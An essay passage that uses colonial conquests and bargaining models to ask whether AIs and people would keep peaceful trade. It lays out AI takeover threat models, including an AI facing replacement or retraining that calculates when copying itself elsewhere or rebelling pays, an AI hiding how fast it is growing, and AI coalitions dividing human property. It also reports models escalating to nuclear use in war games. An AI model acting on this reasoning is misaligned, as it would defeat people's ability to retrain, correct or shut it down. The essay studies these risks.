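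H. L. A. Hart, in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), listed five plain facts that explain why every society has rules against violence and theft, one of which is that people are roughly equal. Nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, because even the strongest must sleep. If some people were far stronger and needed less rest, they would gain much from aggression and little from restraint. Punishment would also fail, because the lawbreakers could defeat the people enforcing the law. Hart expected the weak in such a world to submit to strong protectors on the best terms they could get. The protectors would sometimes fight one another, and would accept rules only on matters they did not think worth fighting over.

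Unlike humans, AI agents are not limited by a need for sleep. Hart's argument also gives people reason to worry about relying on the law after losing their strength. He wrote that a legal system needs the willing support of enough people to keep it running, but can use that support to hold everyone else down.

Hume and Hart reasoned about imaginary creatures. European companies and settlers traded for generations with peoples much weaker than the states backing the Europeans, and the history of that trade shows when it turned into conquest.

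### The Dutch in the Banda Islands

Around 1600 the seven small Banda Islands, 2,000 kilometres east of Java, grew nearly all the world's nutmeg and mace. The islanders grew little food and exchanged their spices for rice and cloth. Van Ittersum (2016), in *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands*, explains that they had prospered by playing Javanese merchants off against one another. The Portuguese, when they came, traded on the same terms as the Javanese.

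The Dutch East India Company wanted a monopoly. In 1609 one of its fleets began building a fort. The islanders had accepted the fort only because they feared an attack, and they then lured the fleet's commander into an ambush and killed him. After a short war, some of the islands' leaders signed a treaty that required them to sell their whole harvest to the company and to get Dutch consent before buying rice from Javanese merchants. The leaders of two islands never agreed to the treaty, and English traders encouraged them to resist.

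A contract extracted in this way gave the company a legal pretext for more force. *1616 Treaty between the Company and the Bandanese* bans sales to the English, the French, the Javanese and everyone else, and obliges the islanders to help recover any spices that reach other buyers, by violence if necessary. The Dutch commander who made the agreement had attacked one of the islands weeks earlier.

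Several things delayed a full conquest. English ships brought supplies and the hope of rescue, and the people of one island, Pulo Run, declared themselves subjects of the English king. In 1618 tropical disease killed many of the Dutch in their forts. An assault by 580 men on the largest island failed because they could not scale its mountain defences, and bad weather prevented a landing on Pulo Run.

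The English stopped being an obstacle in June 1619, when the two companies agreed in London that the English would receive a third of the region's spices and pay a third of the military costs. When the Dutch governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, arrived in 1621 with sixteen warships and nearly 1,000 soldiers, the English were officially his allies and did nothing. Coen executed 48 of the islands' leaders and sent nearly 800 of their relatives to Java as slaves. About 1,000 of an estimated 15,000 inhabitants remained on the islands.

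The directors had been seeking exclusive trade since at least 1608, so the agreement removed an obstacle but did not create the motive. The islanders' skill at growing nutmeg did not protect them either. The directors had already welcomed the idea of settling Chinese people on Pulo Run, and after the conquest the company leased the land to Europeans, many of them former soldiers, and imported slaves to work it. The English gained little from standing aside. They could not keep up with Dutch military spending and withdrew their merchants in 1623.

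### The English in Bengal

The English East India Company tried force in India long before it succeeded. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and lost. It had to pay a fine and ask for the emperor's pardon before it could trade again. For the next two generations it bought cloth from Bengal's weavers, mostly with silver shipped from Europe. London was many months away by sea, and the company had too few soldiers to threaten a large Indian state.

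Both constraints weakened in the eighteenth century. The Mughal Empire began to break up after 1707, and Bengal's governor, the nawab, became its ruler in practice. Britain's wars with France brought troops and warships to India, and the company trained Indian soldiers of its own. In 1756 the nawab captured Calcutta after the company had strengthened its fort without permission and its employees had abused their exemption from customs duties. Robert Clive retook the city and then plotted with some of Bengal's leading bankers and one of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar. At Plassey in 1757 Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army perhaps fifteen times as large. Mir Jafar kept much of that army out of the battle, and the company then made him nawab.

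The company could have gone back to ordinary trade at that point, but its employees used their influence to trade without paying duties, which ruined their Indian competitors. A later nawab, Mir Qasim, responded by abolishing the duties for everyone. The English refused equal terms, and war followed. In 1765 the defeated emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The company could then buy Bengal's cloth with Bengal's taxes, much as German buyers later paid for French trucks with French money.

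Hobbes expected the weak to protect themselves by joining forces against the strong. In Bengal, some of the people best placed to resist joined the stronger side instead, each hoping to gain from a change of ruler. AIs that could offer people money or office might find similar allies, as Karnofsky expects.

### Land treaties in North America

The first English settlers in North America were few, and they needed Native people for food, furs and help in war. They often bought land, because buying was usually cheaper than fighting for it. While Britain and France competed for the continent, the Iroquois and other Native nations could bargain with both. Disease had held up the Dutch in the Banda Islands, but in North America it helped the settlers, because smallpox and other European illnesses killed Native people in enormous numbers.

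France gave up its territory on the North American mainland in 1763, and after 1815 Britain stopped backing Native nations inside the United States. By then the settlers were far more numerous and wanted land more than furs. The law also weakened Native owners' position. Britain had banned private purchases of their land in 1763, and in 1823 the US Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could acquire it. With only one lawful buyer, they could not invite competing bids. Their title also rested on separate rules, so taking their land did not threaten settlers' deeds.

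The Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and good lawyers. In 1832 they won a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored it, and President Andrew Jackson did not make the state obey. A small faction signed away the land in 1835, against the wishes of most Cherokee, and three years later the army began driving out about 16,000 people. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 died. Barnett expects AIs and people to talk and make contracts. The Cherokee could do both, and could also sue, but nobody with enough power to enforce the ruling was willing to do it.

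The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in *Raid or Trade?* (1994) that whether settlers bought land or fought for it depended partly on who bore the burden of fighting. Settlers who had to serve in a local militia risked their own lives, so they had a reason to negotiate. A standing federal army shifted the cost to taxpayers elsewhere, and as the army grew, battles became more common and treaties rarer. Demand for land was rising at the same time, so the army may not explain the whole change, but the pattern fits the record of the British Empire.

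### Why the conquered peoples fared differently

| | What the stronger side wanted | What delayed conquest | What made it possible | What happened to the inhabitants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banda Islands | A monopoly of nutmeg and mace | English rivals, disease, weather | The agreement with the English, a larger fleet | Death, enslavement or flight |
| Bengal | Cloth, then taxes | Mughal power, distance | The empire's decline, more troops, local allies | Most stayed and paid taxes |
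| Native North America | Land | Few settlers, need for furs and allies, rival empires | Rivals' departure, more settlers, a standing army | Removal to smaller territories |

The need for local labour affected what happened after a conquest more than whether one happened. The East India Company needed Bengal's peasants and weavers, so it had no reason to replace them. This gave them only limited protection, since the company went on collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and by some estimates as many as ten million. People whose labour wasn't needed had less protection still. The Dutch could replace the Bandanese, and American settlers wanted land without the people on it.

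These are three cases of conquest, so they cannot show how often trade between unequal parties ends that way. Van Ittersum notes that Europeans struggled to get a foothold in many parts of the world. The Dutch company traded peacefully in Japan, where from 1641 the government confined its merchants to a tiny artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. The company wanted profit just as much there as in the Banda Islands, but it accepted humiliating terms because it had no hope of conquering Japan. This suggests that its behaviour depended on the difference in power rather than on a taste for trade.

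### Countries without armies

Some of the weakest countries have survived, which suggests that power doesn't decide everything. Costa Rica abolished its army in December 1948 and still exists, as do about twenty other countries without one.

But Costa Rica had strong allies. Within days of the decision, armed exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States under a new mutual defence treaty, and diplomatic pressure helped end the incursion. When exiles invaded again in 1955, the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. In 2010 Nicaraguan soldiers occupied a patch of wetland on the border. Costa Rica took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, won in 2015, and later received compensation.

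Hart's forecast that the weak would live under the protection of the strong fits many of the other countries too. The United States is responsible for defending Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. Iceland has no army but belongs to NATO. Britain occupied it in 1940 to keep the Germans out, and Iceland joined the alliance having learned that neutrality was not enough. These countries are therefore poor evidence that a strong party will leave a weak one alone because trade is more profitable, since a potential attacker also has to consider what the protector would do.

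Rivalry among the strong can protect a weak country that has no ally, but only while the rivals would rather leave it alone than divide it. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British Burma and French Indochina, although it had to give up much territory to both. Russia, Prussia and Austria were also rivals, but they divided all of Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795. Fazal found that before 1945, buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were more likely to disappear than other states.

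### The norm against conquest

Alliances and rivalry existed long before 1945, so they cannot easily explain why small states have survived so much better since then. The political scientist Mark Zacher, in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), credited a shared rule against changing borders by force. By his count, about 80 per cent of wars over territory moved a border before 1945, and about 30 per cent did afterwards. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *The Internationalists* (2017), traced the rule to a 1928 treaty renouncing war. Until then, a conqueror gained legal title to whatever it took, and a neutral country broke the law by imposing trade sanctions on it. Afterwards, other governments could refuse to recognise a conquest and impose sanctions on the conqueror.

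The rule probably helps, because it gives many governments the same signal about when to act and against whom. But American dominance and nuclear weapons arrived in the same years as the decline in conquest, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from the rule's. The rule has also failed where powerful governments chose not to enforce it. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and held it for 24 years, while the United States and Australia stayed on good terms with Indonesia. Kuwait had oil and well-armed allies, and a US-led coalition drove Iraq out in 1991.

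Support for the rule has since weakened. When Russia declared in 2022 that it had annexed four more Ukrainian regions, 143 countries voted at the United Nations to condemn the move and five voted against. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump said he would not rule out using force to gain control of Greenland and the Panama Canal. The next month, the United States voted with Russia against a UN resolution demanding that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president in Caracas. Later that month, Trump said he would not use force to take Greenland. Hathaway and Shapiro themselves warned in 2025 that the rule against using force was collapsing.

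The norm against conquest has not vanished, since few governments have recognised Russia's annexations and the small unarmed states all still exist. But its recent history suggests that it depends on the continued support of the strongest states, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to restrain them.

### Would AIs police one another?

People who expect AIs to live peacefully beside humanity often compare them to firms and states. They expect many AI designs, working for many owners, with none strong enough to take everything. One participant in these debates imagines a cat-food company that stops making cat food and tries to conquer the world so that it can make as much as it likes. Competitors that kept improving their flavours would take its customers, and the police, who specialise in stopping such attempts, would defeat it. On this view, AIs that wanted secure property would likewise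 join forces against any AI that tried to seize power. Some supporters conclude that spreading AI widely is safer than concentrating it in a few hands, even careful ones.

The argument is convincing for a lone attacker but less so for a joint attack on a third party. The English and Dutch companies competed fiercely until they agreed on shares of the spice trade. Firms are also a misleading comparison, because the main thing stopping the cat-food company is a government far stronger than any firm. Competition between firms does not by itself protect outsiders. Cattle farmers, for example, compete with one another, but none of them tries to gain an advantage by giving cattle legal rights.

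States are a closer comparison to AIs, since no world government restrains them. Powerful states have sometimes defended small countries and sometimes divided them among themselves. Whether powerful AIs would defend the weak or divide up what the weak have depends on how hard it is for the AIs to agree on a division.

### What it takes to split a coalition

Suppose people own property worth 100 and two equally strong AI groups could seize it. Seizing it would destroy 20, leaving 80. If one group tries alone, the other resists, and each has an even chance of winning the 80 but loses 50 in the fighting. Attacking alone is therefore worth 40 − 50 = −10, so neither group does it. If they cooperate, they can take the property and get 40 each without fighting each other.

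People can try to break up that deal, as Hume thought women broke up the alliance of men. People might offer the first group 50 to refuse the deal, and keep 50 themselves. The second group can then offer the first 60 and keep 20. People can respond by offering the second group 25 to walk away, and the first group can counter by offering it 45. This can go on forever, because whoever is left out of a deal can always offer one of the others a better one. How well people do depends on which two parties manage to reach an agreement and keep to it.

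Three facts about the AIs would change the result.

The first is how alike the two groups are. If both run copies of one model with the same aims, it makes no difference to either which of them holds the property, so an offer to one cannot turn it against the other. People would have to pay the groups more than 80 in total to make refusal worthwhile, leaving themselves less than the 20 that the seizure would have destroyed. This is a realistic danger because a market that appears to contain thousands of separate agents may contain only a few models. But copies of the same model can still be rivals if different owners give them different goals.

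How well AIs can coordinate also matters. Barnett expects AIs to become so numerous that a general conspiracy would be very hard to organise, but a smaller one might be enough. Clive needed the agreement of only a general and some bankers in Bengal, and a coalition of AIs might need only those that control weapons, power stations and chip factories. Present models are not reliable conspirators, since some of those that formed cartels in the vending simulations also broke their agreements. If AIs learned to inspect one another or to make promises they could not break, they could agree more easily to protect everyone's property, but also to divide up the property of people. Better coordination therefore makes peace among AIs more likely, but that peace might not include people.

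A weak AI would have one good reason to refuse to join a coalition, since it might be the next victim. In 1619 the English East India Company agreed to take a one-third share of the spice trade as the junior partner of the Dutch company, and in 1623 the Dutch executed ten of its men at Amboyna. This gives some support to Barnett's claim that AIs would fear the precedent such a coalition would set, although the English had made their agreement with a company that had been capturing their ships.

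Third, it matters whether any of the AIs need people. Suppose the first group would lose 50 in business if people were ruined. An even split of the 80 would leave it 10 worse off, so it would refuse. The second group could still win it over by offering 55 and keeping 25. If the first group stood to lose more than 80, no offer would be enough. Partial dependence therefore makes a coalition against people harder to form but doesn't rule it out.

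AIs of roughly human ability would be well above that threshold, because they would still depend on people for electricity and chips. People could also switch many of them off, so Hobbes's point that the weakest can kill the strongest would apply. A coalition of these AIs would more plausibly try to control people than replace them, because it would need them, as the company in Bengal needed the population it ruled.

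Later AIs might not need people. People's best protection would then be AIs that refused to join a coalition against them whatever they were offered, either because they cared about people or because they were loyal to human owners. In the example, one such group of AIs would be enough, since the other group would not attack alone. But the loyal group would have to be about as strong as its rival, so it would be little help if it ran only small businesses while the other ran the power grid.

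## Shifting power and promises that cannot be kept

The Iroquois' agreements with the settlers lost much of their value once the settlers no longer needed them as allies. A party that foresees such a change has a reason to fight before it happens, even if the other side is treating it well.

### Why rational parties fight at all

War is wasteful, so two sides that could roughly foresee the outcome would both do better to agree on terms than to fight. James Fearon, on whom Barnett relies, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational governments fight anyway.

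Fearon considered three answers. Governments may lack information, since each knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it. They may want something they cannot divide, such as a throne. He doubted that this explains many wars, because the side that gives way can usually accept something else in return. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but one cannot bind itself to keep it.

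Extortion often involves a commitment problem. One of Barnett's critics imagines an AI that threatens to release a virus unless it is paid. Paying would do less harm than a pandemic, but nothing would stop the same AI, or another, from demanding far more five minutes later.

AI agents that could inspect one another might have less trouble with hidden information than governments do. But inspection would not solve a commitment problem, because an agent can be sincere when it makes a promise and still have good reason to break it once it is stronger.

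### Powell's declining power

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell examined wars that happen even though neither side is hiding anything. In a simple version, two sides divide a prize worth 1 in every period. One side is losing power, so it would win a war today with probability p but tomorrow only with probability q. War permanently destroys a share d of the prize, and the winner keeps the rest in every later period. The discount factor is D.

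A prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − D) today, so fighting now is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − D) to the declining side. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get today is the whole prize, 1. From tomorrow the rising side need offer it no more than it could then expect from a war, which is q(1 − d)/(1 − D). The declining side therefore fights now if

p(1 − d)/(1 − D) > 1 + Dq(1 − d)/(1 − D).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − D and rearranging gives

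(p − Dq)(1 − d) > 1 − D.

Suppose p is 0.7, q is 0.3, d is 0.2 and D is 0.9. The left side is 0.344 and the right side is 0.1, so the declining side fights.

| Outcome | Declining side gets | Rising side gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War today | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| A lasting split of 0.6 to 0.4, if both keep to it | 6 | 4 |
| The best peace the declining side can count on | 3.16 | 6.84 |

*Totals over all periods, valued today.*

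Both sides would prefer the lasting split to war. But tomorrow the rising side could expect 5.6 from a war but only 4 from keeping its word, so it would demand new terms, and the declining side would have to accept as little as 0.24 a period. The declining side foresees this, so it rejects the split and attacks.

The speed of the change matters more than its size. If power stayed the same, p would equal q, and the declining side would never gain by fighting. With the other numbers unchanged, it fights if its chance of winning is about to drop from 70 per cent to anything below about 64 per cent. But if the chance falls from 70 to 30 per cent in eight steps of 5 points, no single step causes a war. The rising side can keep the peace at each step by giving up part of the prize, although at first it has to hand over 92 per cent.

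Trade can also prevent the war. The declining side gains 2.44 by fighting, the difference between 5.6 and 3.16. If war would end trade worth g to that side in every period, or 10g in total, then peace is at least as good as war when g is 0.244 or more. That is almost a quarter of the disputed prize, and the declining side must be sure the trade will last. If it is sure only of today's trade, that trade has to be worth 2.44, more than twice the prize. It is hard for the declining side to be sure of later trade, because the rising side could stop trading or demand a larger share of the prize for continuing.

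Even without a shift in power, victory today can be attractive because the winner may never have to arm again. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that when war is not very destructive, this makes peace harder to sustain between rivals of similar size, since they spend the most on arms while the peace lasts. Rough equality may therefore not protect everyone, because it can make an armed peace expensive even though it also makes victory uncertain.

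In a model by the economists Roberto Bonfatti and Kevin O'Rourke, the rising power may start the war. It depends increasingly on an imported raw material that the leading power could cut off, so it attacks before that dependence weakens it. One of their examples is Japan, which sought its own sources of raw materials before the Second World War and faced American embargoes. An AI that relied on people for chips would be in a similar position if it expected them to restrict the supply.

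### People as the declining side

If AIs keep gaining ability, people are the declining side in Powell's model. Fighting could mean shutting the AIs down and banning new ones. Suppose people are certain to succeed today but would have only an even chance tomorrow. With the same discount factor, and leaving trade aside, they gain by acting now unless fighting would destroy more than about 80 per cent of the prize. This would be true even if the AIs had done nothing wrong and meant to keep the peace.

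The calculation treats people as one decision-maker, but a company that sells an AI's work earns the money now and shares the later danger with everyone else, so it has much less reason to stop than people as a whole do. The model is therefore a poor guide to what people will do. It is more useful for showing why an AI's promise of good behaviour might not reassure them, and why an AI that expected to be shut down might hide how quickly its abilities were growing.

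Gradual change would help, because people could adjust the terms while they still had some power to enforce them. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a long intermediate stage. If they are right, that long stage is a better reason for optimism than the fact that war is wasteful, which did not prevent war in the example. A sudden jump in ability would be much more dangerous, even if the AIs ended up no stronger than they would have through gradual change.

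### An AI that expects to be replaced

A particular AI model can also be a declining side. It may be able to copy itself to another company's servers this year but have no chance of doing so after its developer replaces it. Suppose q is 0 and the other numbers stay the same. The model then gains by rebelling if its chance of success is above 12.5 per cent, even if its developer offers it the entire prize for its last period. If the developer offers only a tenth of the prize, a chance above 1.25 per cent is enough.

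These figures assume that the model has a goal that extends beyond its own replacement, and that its successor will not pursue that goal. A model that cares only about finishing its current task has no such reason to rebel. Retraining can give a model the same reason to rebel as replacement, because a model that cares about its present goals would expect its retrained self to abandon them.

A promise to honour the old model's wishes after its retirement might not be enough, because a model stored on a hard drive can do nothing if the developer forgets. A payment today would solve part of this problem if the model could own it, and so would a fund run by an independent trustee whom a court could hold to the agreement. Both require the law to recognise the AI's side of the bargain.

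### Why both sides attack under present law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) base their case for AI legal rights on a game between people and AIs. They assume that the AIs have somewhat different goals than people do, can plan ahead, and are powerful enough that they might win a conflict but are not certain to. Each side can attack the other or ignore it.

| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
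| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs ignore people | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

*Payoffs from Salib and Goldstein. The amounts are illustrative.*

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. For people, an "attack" includes switching an AI off or retraining it. Salib and Goldstein expect owners to want to do this because an AI that shares 80 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40 per cent. The law backs the owner, so an AI that resists one company must expect the government to intervene against it.

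They argue that threatening such an AI with punishment would add nothing, because it already expects the worst. The obvious alternative is a right not to be deleted. In their model, if people exploit AIs that have this right and the AIs obey, the AIs get 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AIs now prefer obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone.

But this peace is fragile. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. People would have to give the AIs at least 1,000 to keep them from rebelling. That would leave people with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. People would also be tempted to take the right back, because whatever it gives the AIs comes out of people's share.

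A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would fail too, because nobody could enforce it after a breach. Salib told Filan that there would be no court to go to if all the judges were dead.

### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs make ordinary contracts, such as one to invent a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a contract of that size. AIs would also need the right to own property, or anyone could take their earnings. And they would need the right to sue those who harm them, or people could use threats to force bad terms on them. Salib notes in his interview that the law today would treat any coins in an AI's digital wallet as its developer's property.

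In the model, each honest trade gives both sides 3, and they can then trade again. Attacking a trading partner still brings 5,000 but ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, so trading is the better choice.

The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor of 0.99 from one trade to the next, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300. Reaching 5,000 requires a discount factor of at least 0.9994. If trades are daily, this means valuing next year's gains at about 80 per cent of today's, which is not very demanding. If trades are yearly, even a perfectly patient AI would attack if it saw more than a 0.06 per cent chance each year that the relationship would end.

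The model also assumes that an attacker loses everything it has already earned from trade. The appendix gives an example with three rounds, in which each honest trade is worth 4 and an attacker ends up with 10 in total, whenever it attacks. Three honest trades bring 12, so nobody attacks. But an AI that could trade twice, keep its 8 and then gain another 10 by attacking would end up with 18. If attackers can keep their past earnings, peace depends entirely on how much trade is still to come. Trade can still be worth more than attacking if the future is long enough, and the main version of the model assumes there is no fixed last round.

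Even if AIs have rights, the game has two stable outcomes. Each side wants to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them. People would give up some of what they could extract from those AIs, so the AIs would have a reason to believe that people meant to cooperate.

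### Who would enforce the rights

The courts that enforce the small contracts would not survive the kind of attack the contracts are supposed to prevent. Salib and Goldstein accept that neither side can make a binding promise not to destroy the courts, but they reply that neither would need to, because each side would protect the courts in order to keep trading. If so, the law supports the peace but cannot create it where trade is worth too little.

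They also answer the objection that law is irrelevant when the stakes are this high. Judges and police officers usually follow written law, and few would protect an AI's property without a law requiring it just because they had concluded that peace was in everyone's interest. Changing the law takes years. If a peaceful outcome depends on everyone expecting it, a public rule can also help create that expectation. This argument is convincing for AIs of roughly human ability, which would have to deal with human judges and police, but it matters less for later AIs that could ignore them.

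Another difficulty is whether AIs would trust people. Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that an early grant of rights would not trap humanity, because people would probably override the rights if AIs did something frightening. But AIs can read this reassurance too, and an honest AI might reasonably fear losing its property because of what another AI had done. That fear would weaken the signal that early rights were supposed to send.

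### Whether rights would speed the shift in power

An AI that can own property can buy computers, influence and perhaps weapons. The rights that give it a reason to keep the peace could therefore also help it win a later war.

Salib and Goldstein reply that this can happen only in a narrow set of cases. A weak AI could not do much harm with its earnings, and an overwhelmingly strong one would not need rights to win. For AIs in between, conflict is almost certain in their model without rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it. They admit that the delay could be dangerous, because an AI that people had some chance of defeating might use the time to become too strong to defeat. They still think the benefits are likely to outweigh this risk.

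The reply depends heavily on conflict being almost certain without rights, which follows from the payoffs they chose. They acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, including some in which both sides might keep the peace without new rights. If one of those games is more accurate, rights would remove less danger and could still speed up the shift in power.

Salib and Goldstein also believe that mutually beneficial trade avoids the trap in which a declining power attacks a rising one. Powell's model shows that this claim is too strong. The declining side in the example would gain 0.1 a period from trade but would still attack, because it needs 0.244 to refrain from attacking. Salib and Goldstein's own game cannot capture this problem, because neither side's strength changes from one trade to the next.

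They take the problem more seriously in their practical proposals, which would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets. The law could ban AIs from investing in weapons or political influence and make them report how they use their computers. Penalties would depend on how much power a breach could bring, since a fine based on the harm done so far could be zero.

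They also suggest that people improve their own ability to do damage. One idea is a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs seized power. Losing that production might hurt AIs much more than people. Once finished, the system could deter an attack by AIs that still needed new chips. But while people were building it, AIs would have a reason to attack before people could cut off their supplies, as Bonfatti and O'Rourke's rising power does.

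### When human work loses its value

Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights would stop protecting people if human labour became worthless to AIs. People could keep selling land, chips and other property for a while, but the trade would end once they had sold what the AIs wanted.

Salib and Goldstein expect that point to come later than many people think, partly because of comparative advantage. They argue that greater ability could even help. An AI short of energy would have a reason to let people starve, but a more capable one might build fusion reactors and stop competing with people for energy. AIs that gained from human work might also pay to improve human skills, just as companies train workers abroad. The law could slow AIs' progress at the jobs people still do better, although Salib and Goldstein admit that people would then gain less from AI.

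These replies are possible, but an AI cannot be sure of any of them years in advance. That uncertainty matters even before human labour loses its value. In Powell's example, trade had to be worth 0.244 a period if it was certain to continue, but ten times as much if only today's trade was certain. People who expect to have nothing to sell in ten years are already in the second case.

The case for rights is fairly strong for AIs of roughly human ability, which would still need people, but much weaker for later AIs. In the same interview, Salib agrees that an AI with almost nothing to fear from people would not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it could do better by winning a war than by leaving people alone.

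### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when war is an option. Rivera and colleagues reported in 2024 that several early models tended to escalate simple conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the description of the crisis strongly affected their behavior.

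Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When a model made a nuclear threat or strike, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

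All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other.

In every game that put a rising power against a declining one, Payne found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted, as Powell's declining side does. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had read in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again. One leader played by Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage.

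GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a stated deadline and lost all four of those it played against the other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne cannot be sure that the deadline caused the change.

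All three models are now old, and they were playing characters in a fictional crisis. The instructions described one of these characters as a risk-taker. Each game also ended with a winner and a loser, so it could not reward a peace that benefited both sides. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would give up profitable trade for a war. They are better evidence that a model can seem peaceful while it has time to wait, then attack when it expects to lose by waiting longer.
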